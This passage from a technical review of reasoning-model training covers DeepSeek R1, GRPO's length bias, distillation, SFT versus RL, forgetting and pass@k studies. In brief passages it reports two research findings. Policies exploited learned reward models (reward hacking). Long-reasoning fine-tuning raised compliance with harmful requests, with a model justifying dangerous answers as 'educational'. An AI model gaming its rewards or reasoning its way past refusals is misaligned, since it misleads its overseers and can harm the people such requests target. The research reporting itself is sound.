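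Longer reasoning did help the finished R1. On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, it solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Taking a majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens in total than R1 but barely improved the result. GPT-4o could not use one separate attempt to build on another, whereas R1 could return to an earlier mistake within a single long attempt. R1 also used more tokens on harder problems, from fewer than 7,000 on the simplest to more than 18,000 on the hardest.

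### Self-checking before any RL

The preprint described reflection as arising spontaneously during RL. Two months later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) published the main challenge to that account, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 MATH questions in DeepSeek's template and checked its answers for self-reflection with both a keyword search and a language model. The base model already produced a fair amount of it. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and went on to a correct formula. Nearly all the other base models they tested also showed self-reflection.

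R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but Liu and colleagues found that its responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. So reflection, the behavior that attracted the most attention, may not be what raised its scores. RL could have improved accuracy in less visible ways, such as by making the model choose a suitable method sooner or calculate more carefully.

DeepSeek's later account is close to this view. Guo and colleagues write that the pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model had seen many examples of reasoning and could propose plausible solutions. RL could then pick out and strengthen the good ones. They also say that some web pages in the data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek had not added such text on purpose.

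The base model may therefore have picked up long reasoning from o1's output. Guo and colleagues tested this by running RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1-preview. After about 10,000 RL updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. RL can thus produce a large gain without any text from a reasoning model in pre-training. The model may still have learned to reflect from its pre-training data, since ordinary mathematical writing also contains checks and corrections.

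How much RL improves a model depends heavily on the base model. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried the same approach on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved much on AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more made large gains. Guo and colleagues conclude that the base model must be large for this approach to work, but their success with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that the pre-training data also matters.

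Liu and colleagues tested this more directly with Llama-3.2-3B. RL barely improved the original model, but it helped much more after further pre-training on mathematical text. They also found that all the base models they tested solved problems within eight attempts often enough for RL to have correct answers to reinforce.

Many attempts to reproduce R1-Zero used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, whose scores before RL can be misleading. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five mathematics tests when Liu and colleagues gave it only the question, but 7.9% when they used DeepSeek's template. They suspect that Alibaba had pre-trained it on questions joined to their answers, so any template made the text less like its training data. With suitable training problems, RL raised the average to about 40% with either prompt, a gain of about 7 points without a template and 32 with DeepSeek's.

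This objection applies less to R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3-Base rarely answered questions given without a template, and the template made it more likely to answer. The base model's 15.6% on AIME is therefore probably a fair baseline for a single attempt.

### A length bias in GRPO

Liu and colleagues also found a reason why answers could grow longer without getting better. In the version of GRPO from *DeepSeekMath*, the objective divides each answer's advantage by its length in tokens. In the group with two right answers, a wrong answer of 500 tokens gets a penalty of about 0.0012 per token, while one of 5,000 tokens gets only about 0.00012. Because long wrong answers are penalized less per token, the model drifts towards longer wrong answers. Among right answers the bias favors short ones, but on hard problems most answers are wrong.

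Dividing by the standard deviation also biases training towards problems that are very easy or very hard for the model. When one answer in a group of eight is right, the standard deviation is 0.33, and when four are right it is 0.5, so the same difference in reward counts about 1.5 times as much in the first group.

Their remedy, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), leaves out both divisions. Liu and colleagues compared it with the original on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Answers grew longer with both methods while the reward was rising. Once the improvement slowed, they kept growing with GRPO but leveled off with Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter, and its accuracy was about the same. Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which reached 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours on eight GPUs.

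Part of the growth in length in such experiments is therefore a by-product of the formula. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five popular open-source versions of PPO, so the problem is not limited to GRPO. It is unclear how much the bias affected R1-Zero, because the formula in both of DeepSeek's papers on R1 has no division by length, although the one in *DeepSeekMath* does. The bias cannot explain the rise in accuracy, and responses still grew somewhat in the experiment after Liu and colleagues removed the bias.

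### Step-level rewards and tree search

Before R1, many researchers expected that a model would need more guidance than a reward based on its final answer. DeepSeek itself had explored rewarding individual steps. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al.) described a form of GRPO in which a process reward model scores every step. Each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after it.

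For R1, DeepSeek tried process reward models again and abandoned them. It was hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and harder to decide whether a step was correct. Labels from a model were not reliable enough, and human labels were too slow to collect at scale. The policy also learned to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model would have taken more compute and complicated the pipeline. Guo and colleagues still consider process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues used theirs at OpenAI.

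DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. The model divided its answer into parts, and the search explored different continuations of each part, using a value model to choose which to pursue. DeepSeek planned to improve the policy and the value model together over repeated rounds of training. But a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, far more than the few dozen moves a chess position allows. To keep the search manageable, DeepSeek limited how far it could extend each branch, and the model then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train well enough to guide the search.

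Tree search and PPO both depend on judging a half-finished solution, which proved difficult. GRPO avoids this problem by scoring only complete answers. Guo and colleagues add that their failed attempts do not prove that the other methods cannot work.

A Chinese competitor independently reached a similar conclusion in *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025), which describes a model that handles both images and text and learned to reason through RL. According to *Scaling RL with LLMs*, a summary from the training provider DAIR.AI, the team used neither tree search nor a value function and let the model work with up to 128,000 tokens of context. The model scored 77.5% on AIME and 96.2% on MATH-500, close to R1's 79.8% and 97.3%. Two companies thus matched o1 on such tests in the same month with fairly simple RL, so R1's results are less likely to have depended on some peculiarity of DeepSeek's setup.

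### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at problems with checkable answers and poor at much else. The table compares it with DeepSeek-V3 and the finished R1. Aider tests code editing in several programming languages.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 43.2 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
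| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| Aider | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| IFEval | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero scored below its base model's 58.6 on IFEval, a test of instruction following. To produce a model that people could use, DeepSeek started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained it in four stages.

The first stage was SFT on a few thousand long chains of thought, which DeepSeek calls cold-start data. DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept those that were correct and readable, and had people rewrite some of them in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. This fixed the mixed languages and poor layout. In the preprint, DeepSeek explained the stage partly as a way to avoid an unstable start to RL. In the *Nature* version, it called the motive "primarily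 product-driven", because users like reasoning that reads like a person thinking.

R1's conversational style is therefore a poor guide to what a model learns from RL. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 uses "I" because DeepSeek chose training examples that did. Guo and colleagues warn that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and they attribute it to DeepSeek's design rather than to any human-like intelligence in the model.

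DeepSeek next used RL on reasoning problems, much as it had for R1-Zero. Language mixing returned during training, so DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the desired language. Guo and colleagues tested this reward separately on a 7-billion-parameter model, where the mixing got steadily worse without it. The reward kept the language consistent, which made the chain of thought easier to read. Mathematics scores held up, but programming scores fell slightly.

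For the third stage, DeepSeek sampled many answers from the model from the second stage and kept about 600,000 reasoning examples that were correct and readable. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, as in STaR. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks whose answers a program can't easily check, then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the whole set. This stage restored the general abilities neglected during RL on reasoning problems. DeepSeek also used these examples to train smaller models.

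The last stage was RL on all kinds of prompts. Reasoning problems kept their rule-based rewards, while two learned reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness on the rest. The helpfulness score depended only on the final summary, to reduce interference with the reasoning, but the harmlessness score covered the whole response. This stage also hurt performance on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, where R1 scored 63.7%, below DeepSeek-V3's 68.0%, because it declined to answer some questions. According to the *DeepSeek-R1* preprint, it would have scored above 70% without the safety training.

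DeepSeek saved learned rewards for the end of training because a policy can exploit them. In one of its experiments, the score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while the policy's accuracy on Codeforces problems fell. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, adds that such rewards become workable only after the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning robust.

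Guo and colleagues measured programming ability after each stage on LiveCodeBench, with the problems divided by difficulty. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 98.1 | 58.8 | 17.1 |
| R1 after the first SFT stage | 99.5 | 73.3 | 23.2 |
| R1 after reasoning RL | 100.0 | 81.8 | 30.4 |
| R1 after the second SFT stage | 100.0 | 81.4 | 33.2 |
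| R1 after the final RL stage | 100.0 | 83.5 | 34.4 |

Surprisingly, the model in the second row, after SFT on a few thousand examples and before any RL of its own, solved more medium and hard problems than R1-Zero did after about 10,000 steps of RL. Many of those examples were R1-Zero's own successful solutions, so they were themselves a product of RL. The set also drew on a large collection of contest problems, for which DeepSeek had built new tests to filter out faulty programs.

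Reasoning RL then added 8.5 points on medium problems and 7.2 on hard ones, more than the two later stages together. DeepSeek started the third stage from the base model instead of the RL-trained model, so anything that model had learned in this round of RL reached the final R1 only through SFT on the answers it had produced.

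## Supervised fine-tuning against RL on the same problems

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from R1's third training stage to fine-tune six smaller models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. Four were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series and two from Meta's Llama 3 series. This is distillation, in which a student model learns from the output of a stronger teacher. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each student went through the data only two or three times. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek gave the students no RL.

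The distilled models are the strongest evidence for SFT. DeepSeek fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on the 800,000 examples and trained another with more than 10,000 steps of RL on its own answers. The distilled copy solved 72.6% of AIME 2024 problems in one attempt, and the RL copy solved 47.0%. On LiveCodeBench the scores were 57.2% and 40.2%.

Distillation provided much richer training data than RL. An 8,000-token solution gives the student 8,000 targets, while an outcome reward gives it one number per attempt. The solutions also came from a model about 20 times as large as the student. The comparison therefore shows that a small model learns more from copying a strong reasoner than from practicing alone, but not which method is better when there is no stronger model to copy.

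In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) needed far fewer examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality, each paired with a written chain of thought. They also controlled how long the model reasoned. If it tried to stop early, their program added "Wait" and let it continue, and if it ran too long, the program ended the reasoning and made it answer. The model scored 50% on AIME 2024 without this control and 57% with it, a difference of two problems out of 30. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 44.6%. Muennighoff and colleagues report a relative lead of up to 27% over o1-preview, which is about 12 percentage points on AIME.

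A thousand solutions can't teach a model much mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from Muennighoff and colleagues' result that the ability to reason is already latent in the pre-trained weights. The evidence fits that view, but Muennighoff and colleagues did not start from a base model. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained to solve problems step by step.

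In all these cases, the copied solutions came from a model already trained to reason. The first s1 dataset used solutions from Google's Gemini, and s1.1 used solutions from R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3-8B also skipped RL, but its teacher was a 235-billion-parameter model that had been trained with RL. Once a teacher can reason, SFT can pass that ability on with little compute. To compare SFT with RL, researchers have to use the same problems for both and track where the solutions come from.

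### The claim that SFT memorizes

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested how models trained with SFT and RL perform when the rules change after training. In one task, a model combined the numbers on four playing cards to reach a target. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another, a model navigated city streets. Models trained with RL handled the new rules, while models given more SFT tended to keep applying the old ones. The same contrast appeared when the researchers changed how the images looked.

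Chu and colleagues ran RL on models that had already gone through SFT, because in these experiments RL did not succeed without the stable output format that SFT provided. They were therefore comparing RL with further SFT from the same starting point.

One reason for the difference is how strongly each method pulls towards unfamiliar text. Treating SFT as RL with a reward only for exact copies, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, write the update for an example answer $y^*$ as a policy gradient with a weight $w(y)$:

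$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[w(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad w(y) = \begin{cases} 1/\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) & \text{if } y \text{ is the example} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Supervised fine-tuning weights the example answer by a reward of 1 divided by the model's probability of giving that answer. If the model would write the example once in a million attempts, the weight is one million. RL does not divide by the probability, so on average it barely changes the probability of an answer that the model rarely gives.

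In ordinary SFT, the large weight from this division and the low probability cancel exactly, because the example comes from the dataset and doesn't have to be sampled from the model. The push on any one token's score never exceeds 1, as in the earlier four-answer example, although Gan and colleagues argue that the division makes SFT's gradients explode. SFT still pulls the model towards the example however unlikely the model was to produce it, while RL mostly changes how often the model gives responses it already produces.

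RL does not always score higher than SFT. Gan and colleagues compared SFT on 100,000 examples with GRPO on eight attempts at each of 10,000 problems. On MATH, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 59.1% to 73.3%, while SFT raised it to 67.2%. DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct started at 42.7% and reached 46.5% with SFT and 43.4% with GRPO.

### Giving SFT as many answers as RL

An RL run usually samples several answers to each problem, while an SFT dataset often has only one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues asked whether this difference explains RL's advantage in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, then tested it on mathematics and on 12 other benchmarks covering subjects such as science, planning and common sense. GRPO sampled eight answers per problem, or about 138,000 in total.

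The answers for SFT came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and from the Qwen2.5-7B model that had just been trained with RL. The SFT data started with one correct answer per problem, and the number was then increased until it matched the RL run.

| Training | Answers used | Average on 12 non-mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 33.8 |
| RL | 138,000 | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | 15,600 | 34.9 |
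| SFT on the RL model's answers | 14,500 | 38.7 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the RL model's answers | 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT on 90% RL model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 138,000 | 44.4 |

With one answer per problem, SFT matched RL on mathematics. The five mathematics tests averaged 50.9 after RL, and 50.3 and 51.3 after SFT on the two sources. SFT trailed only on other subjects, and that gap closed when it had as many answers as RL. Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalize even better than RL, but its lead of 0.6 points is about the size of the statistical error from the choice of test questions. They also trained each model only once, so the figures don't account for variation between training runs, and it is safer to treat the result as a tie. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best SFT mixture and RL also tied, at 42.6 and 42.5.

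The source of the answers mattered at least as much as their number. SFT on 138,000 answers from the RL model scored 7 points higher than SFT on the same number from the stronger model. SFT therefore caught up with RL by using answers from a model that had already been trained with RL from the same base model. The experiment shows that SFT can teach a model what RL learned, but not that it could have done so without the RL run.

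Part of the original gap may also have come from the format of the replies. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, so random guessing scores about 10%. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem, the model scored 1.1%, which suggests that the scoring program often could not find an answer in the model's replies. The RL model scored 45.7%. MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+ account for nearly three quarters of the gap in average score. Without them, the RL model averages 44.7, and the two SFT models trained on one answer per problem average 43.2 and 41.7. All three are above the base model's 37.5.

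Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to its variety. They had a language model label the methods used in each solution, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction, and found 138 methods. One answer per problem from the RL model covered 101 of them, and eight answers per problem covered 132. They count a method as covered once it appears 100 times, so some of this increase comes just from having eight times as much text. But they also trained a model only on answers that used common methods. On MMLU-Pro, its correct answers used rare methods 40 times, compared with 108 for a model trained on the full range of methods.

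They support this explanation with a theorem about a very small transformer. In it, SFT fails on new problems that need a method too rare in its data, while RL learns all the correct methods equally. The RL result assumes that the model starts with no preference among the methods. A real pre-trained model has strong preferences, and the four-answer example showed that RL can then make the model favor the common solution even more.

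### Filtering a model's own samples

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which STaR used, trains a model on its own correct answers, so it needs no stronger teacher. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared this method with GRPO using the same problems and answer checker, and registered predictions before any training.

The problems were short chains of operations on a range of integers. A simple one might be to take the numbers from 7 to 32, keep the multiples of 7, triple them and find the sum, which is 210. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of weights and trains only those. In the fine-tuning runs, the base model answered each problem 192 times before training. In the GRPO runs, the model produced 19,200 answers as it trained, over 300 steps. For each set of training problems, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for fine-tuning and only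 one for GRPO, so that badly chosen fine-tuning settings could not explain a win for GRPO.

The three training sets were 100 easy problems, 100 of mixed difficulty, and a curated set of 73 from the mixed set. The curated set kept only problems the base model had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. The table gives the percentage of 300 new problems that each model solved, averaged over three runs. The base model solved 67.3%.

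| Training problems | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

GRPO still led rejection-sampling fine-tuning when Chaudhry counted every GRPO answer that hit the length limit as wrong and every such answer from the other method as right. On a harder test, too many of GRPO's answers hit the limit to support a conclusion. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning hardly improved on the base model with any of the three sets, so GRPO's lead reflects the weakness of this version of the method as much as GRPO's own strength.

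The curated set tested an explanation that Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* They studied models that handle images and text, and attributed much of RL's advantage to the way it filters out problems that the model always or never solves. SFT on data filtered by difficulty could match or beat GRPO on unfamiliar tests in their study. Chaudhry had predicted that the curated problems would recover most of GRPO's lead, but fine-tuning on them scored 2.7 points lower than fine-tuning on the full mixed set. That difference is close to the variation Chaudhry saw from running the same test on another machine, so curation may have done no harm, but it clearly did not help.

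Even when the problems are well chosen, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and GRPO weight them differently. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps every correct answer, so a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ supplies a number of examples proportional to $p$, and easy problems supply far more than hard ones. In GRPO, the advantages of the correct answers to a problem add up to about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times the group size when the group is large.

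| Chance of solving the problem | Examples kept from 192 samples | GRPO's total push, per answer sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 173 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 96 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 19 | 0.30 |

The fine-tuned model gets nine times as many examples from the easiest of these problems as from the hardest, while GRPO treats the two alike. In Chaudhry's mixed set, hard problems made up 34% of the problems but supplied only 7.5% of the fine-tuning examples. Most of GRPO's gain in the mixed and curated runs came on hard test problems, where accuracy rose from the base model's 29.0% to 58.0% and 52.7%, respectively. Limiting the number of examples per problem might narrow the gap, but Chaudhry did not test this.

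Chaudhry also tested fresher fine-tuning samples by running three rounds on the curated set, with each round sampling from the model the previous round produced. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, which closed about 30% of the gap to GRPO. The other 70% could come from any of the remaining differences, including GRPO's use of wrong answers, its 300 sample refreshes instead of three, its higher learning rate and its larger number of samples.

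### Training for longer, with better solutions

SFT can also look worse than it is if researchers stop training too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions from Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct answers. They trained for eight passes over the data (640 steps) and tested the model along the way. The figures are percentages.

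| Benchmark | Before training | After 20 steps | After 640 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8 | 68.2 | 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 14.8 | 55.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 41.8 | 28.3 | 63.3 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 36.1 | 68.9 |

Training on mathematics ultimately made the model better at programming, science and following instructions, although its programming was much worse at step 20. The length of its answers helps explain the dip. On programming problems, they grew from about 800 tokens to 22,000 by step 40, then shrank to 12,500. Early on, the model had learned to write at length and keep trying new approaches, but often without making progress. Useful checking became more common later.

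The quality of the solutions made a large difference. When Ren and colleagues used the same problems with short human-written solutions of mixed quality, the LiveCodeBench score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%, and even the MATH-500 score fell slightly. In another test, they trained only on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The long solutions contained plenty of trial, error and checking but hardly any mathematics beyond arithmetic, yet AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 14.7% to 41.7%. The model had learned a way of working that carried over to other problems, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only memorize during SFT.

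The model also had to be capable enough to use what it copied. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on the same mathematics data, fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH-500 and kept writing very long answers. In one, it wrote dozens of times that it would check the same three numbers, until it ran out of space.

Ren and colleagues then ran GRPO on the 14-billion-parameter model, with the same problems and the same number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning benchmarks, with 66.0% on AIME 2024 against 19.7% for the better GRPO run. As in DeepSeek's 32B comparison, SFT trained the model on a stronger model's solutions, while GRPO trained it only on its own attempts. The two methods also used different amounts of compute, and GRPO's result depended on its reward setup. Ren and colleagues present the comparison as evidence that the ranking depends on such choices, and do not claim that SFT is better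 in general.

The improvement in reasoning came with a decline in safety. Ren and colleagues gave the models harmful requests and measured how often they complied fully. The rate was 20.0% for Qwen3-14B-Base, 23.3% after training on the mathematics solutions without their long reasoning, and 53.7% after training with it. The problems and final solutions were the same, so the long reasoning caused most of the increase. The trained model often wrote that a request was dangerous, then justified answering it anyway, for example because the answer would serve "educational purposes". Ren and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat a refusal as an obstacle to work around.

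This training used no reward, so RL is not the only method that can weaken refusals while improving reasoning. Distillation can also leave out the teacher's safety training. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* notes that DeepSeek used a safety reward model, trained on 106,000 labeled prompts, in R1's final RL stage, but documents no equivalent step for the distilled models.

### Forgetting and RL's Razor

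A model can improve at one task while getting worse at others, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting SFT and RL cause. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty.

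They trained dozens of models with different settings, because any method can avoid forgetting by learning very little. For each level of success at the new task, they measured how well the best model still did on unrelated benchmarks. RL improved the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere. SFT reached similar success but lost much more of the old abilities, most sharply after training on mathematics.

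Shenfeld and colleagues traced the difference to how far training had moved the model's answers. Many policies can solve a task equally well but differ greatly in how far they are from the starting model. Suppose a model sees a handwritten even digit and can answer with any even number. Before training, it answers "4" with probability 0.40, "8" with probability 0.10, and an odd number the rest of the time. The table shows two policies that both succeed 99% of the time.

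| | "4" | "8" | Odd number | Forward KL from the starting model | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy that keeps the old balance | 0.792 | 0.198 | 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Policy that nearly always answers "8" | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 3.20 | 2.16 |

An outcome reward gives the two policies the same score. SFT leads to the last row if whoever wrote the labels happened to choose "8" every time. RL starts from the model's own answers, so it is much more likely to reinforce "4".

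In a small experiment on almost this task, the researchers trained a simple network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further to tell even digits from odd and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve fitted to the forward KL from the starting model, measured only on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$) across both SFT and RL. How much the network's weights changed explained between 34% and 58%, depending on how they measured the change. For the language models, KL explained 71%.

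To test whether the correlation was causal, they also changed the distance directly. For the digit task, they worked out the labels that would make the network perfectly accurate with the smallest possible KL, and trained it on those labels with SFT. This network forgot less than the one trained with RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained network caused about as little forgetting as RL itself. How much a model forgets therefore seems to depend much more on which answers it learns to give than on whether it learns them through SFT or RL.

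RL differs from ordinary SFT in that it trains on the model's own samples and lowers the probability of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two differences on the chemistry task by adding two further methods, and found that using the model's own samples protected its old abilities. The first method sampled from the current model but trained only on correct answers, a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning with continuously refreshed samples. It caused roughly as little forgetting as GRPO. The second lowered the probability of wrong answers but took all its text from outside the model, and it caused roughly as much forgetting as SFT.

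Their mathematical argument begins with filtering. If we discard a model's wrong answers and keep the relative probabilities of the right ones, we get the always-correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from that model. This reverse KL is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the model's original probability of answering correctly. In the digit example, it is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training ends at the closest policy of this kind that the model can represent. Their proof treats training as alternating between filtering the answers and refitting the model to the ones kept. Ordinary small updates do not follow that path exactly, so RL does not always find the closest solution, although it tends to stay close to its starting point. In the four-answer example, RL without a KL penalty changed the ratio between the two correct answers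 from 3:1 to about 14:1, while filtering alone would have left it unchanged.

The language-model results come from a 3-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already instruction-tuned, so it had many trained behaviors to lose. Ren and colleagues started from base models and trained for longer, and their SFT models ended up better at most other tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge they don't know why a larger KL on the new task damages old abilities, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

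Testing a model on only a few standard benchmarks can also miss forgetting. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models with up to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data and tracked a wide range of abilities and tendencies. One 80-billion-parameter Qwen model kept its scores on MMLU-Pro and IFEval after training on legal text, but its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%. SFT caused the most forgetting overall, while DPO caused less and could restore some of what SFT had removed.

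DPO had a milder effect even though it trains on fixed pairs rather than fresh samples. This may be because it measures each answer against a reference model, which holds the trained model closer to where it started. SimPO, which pushed down outside answers in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment, is a relative of DPO that has no reference model. Thede and colleagues did not test RL, so their results can't show whether RL would have done even better.

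### Four differences between the methods

SFT and RL usually differ in whose answers they train on, how many answers they use, what they do with failed answers, and how often they sample new ones. The experiments get different results partly because they change different combinations of these factors.

Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can add skills that the student would take very long to find on its own, which is why distillation beat RL for DeepSeek and for Ren and colleagues. Text close to the student's own style is easier for it to learn and disturbs its existing abilities less. Hou and colleagues' 7-point difference between sources and Shenfeld and colleagues' results on forgetting both support this. The two advantages can conflict, and the best mixture seems to vary with the model. Hou and colleagues got their best results with 10% of the text from Qwen3-14B when they trained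 Qwen2.5-7B, and with 50% when they trained Qwen3-8B-Base.

In Hou and colleagues' experiment, more answers per problem helped SFT considerably, and repeating a smaller set was not a substitute. With the same amount of computation, training on 39,600 correct answers three times did worse than training on 138,000 different answers once. Ren and colleagues found that repetition worked better. With 640 updates of the same size, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, while one pass through 20,000 gave 48.0%. Their solutions were long and came from another model, so the student may have needed repetition to learn an unfamiliar style, whereas Hou and colleagues' best data was mostly in a style the student already knew.

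RL lowers the probability of wrong answers, but when Hou and colleagues matched the total number of answers, SFT trained the model to copy all 138,000, of which 71% were wrong. The model still improved, probably because most of the steps were sound. One language model judged the reasoning before the final answer to be correct or mostly correct in 91% of a sample of these wrong answers, and another did so in 82%. When the researchers replaced about 10,000 wrong answers with right ones, the average score hardly changed, from 43.7 to 43.4.

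It is less clear how much RL gains from making failed answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues removed this part of the training without increasing forgetting. Chaudhry cites work by Zhu and colleagues (2025) in which training only on failures often matched GRPO. Both results can be true because probabilities must add up to 1, so making wrong answers less likely has much the same effect as making right ones more likely. The two approaches may still differ in how many alternative solutions the model can still produce.

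**How often the model samples again.** Chaudhry's method sampled once, or three times in the longer version, and fell well short of GRPO. Two earlier studies that Chaudhry discusses, by Xiong and colleagues and by Samineni and colleagues (both 2025), sampled from the current model at every round and found that filtered fine-tuning came close to GRPO. Xiong and colleagues also used about 860,000 problems, while Chaudhry used at most 100. In Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison of offline and online DPO, changing only the source of the samples also removed most of the gap with GRPO.

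SFT on the model's own filtered answers, refreshed at every step, is a simple form of RL. It differs from GRPO mainly in the baseline and the weight given to each problem. Chaudhry did not test a version that refreshes answers at every step and gives hard problems equal weight. That test would show how much of GRPO's remaining lead comes from its use of failures.

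## What RL changes in a base model

Hou and colleagues found that SFT on an RL-trained model's answers can pass on most of what RL achieved, but this doesn't show whether RL taught the original model anything new or only made it more reliable. The difference affects how developers should use their compute, because if RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, new ones have to come from pre-training or a stronger teacher.

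### Pass@k curves that cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish between these possibilities by comparing models before and after RL, using the same prompts and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. If RL adds abilities, the trained model should solve problems that its starting model fails to solve even after hundreds of attempts. The mathematics tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and further tests covered programming and problems with images.

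The RL models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew, usually into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test with many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its RL version at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues saw the same change during a single run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones. The figures are percentages.

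| | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

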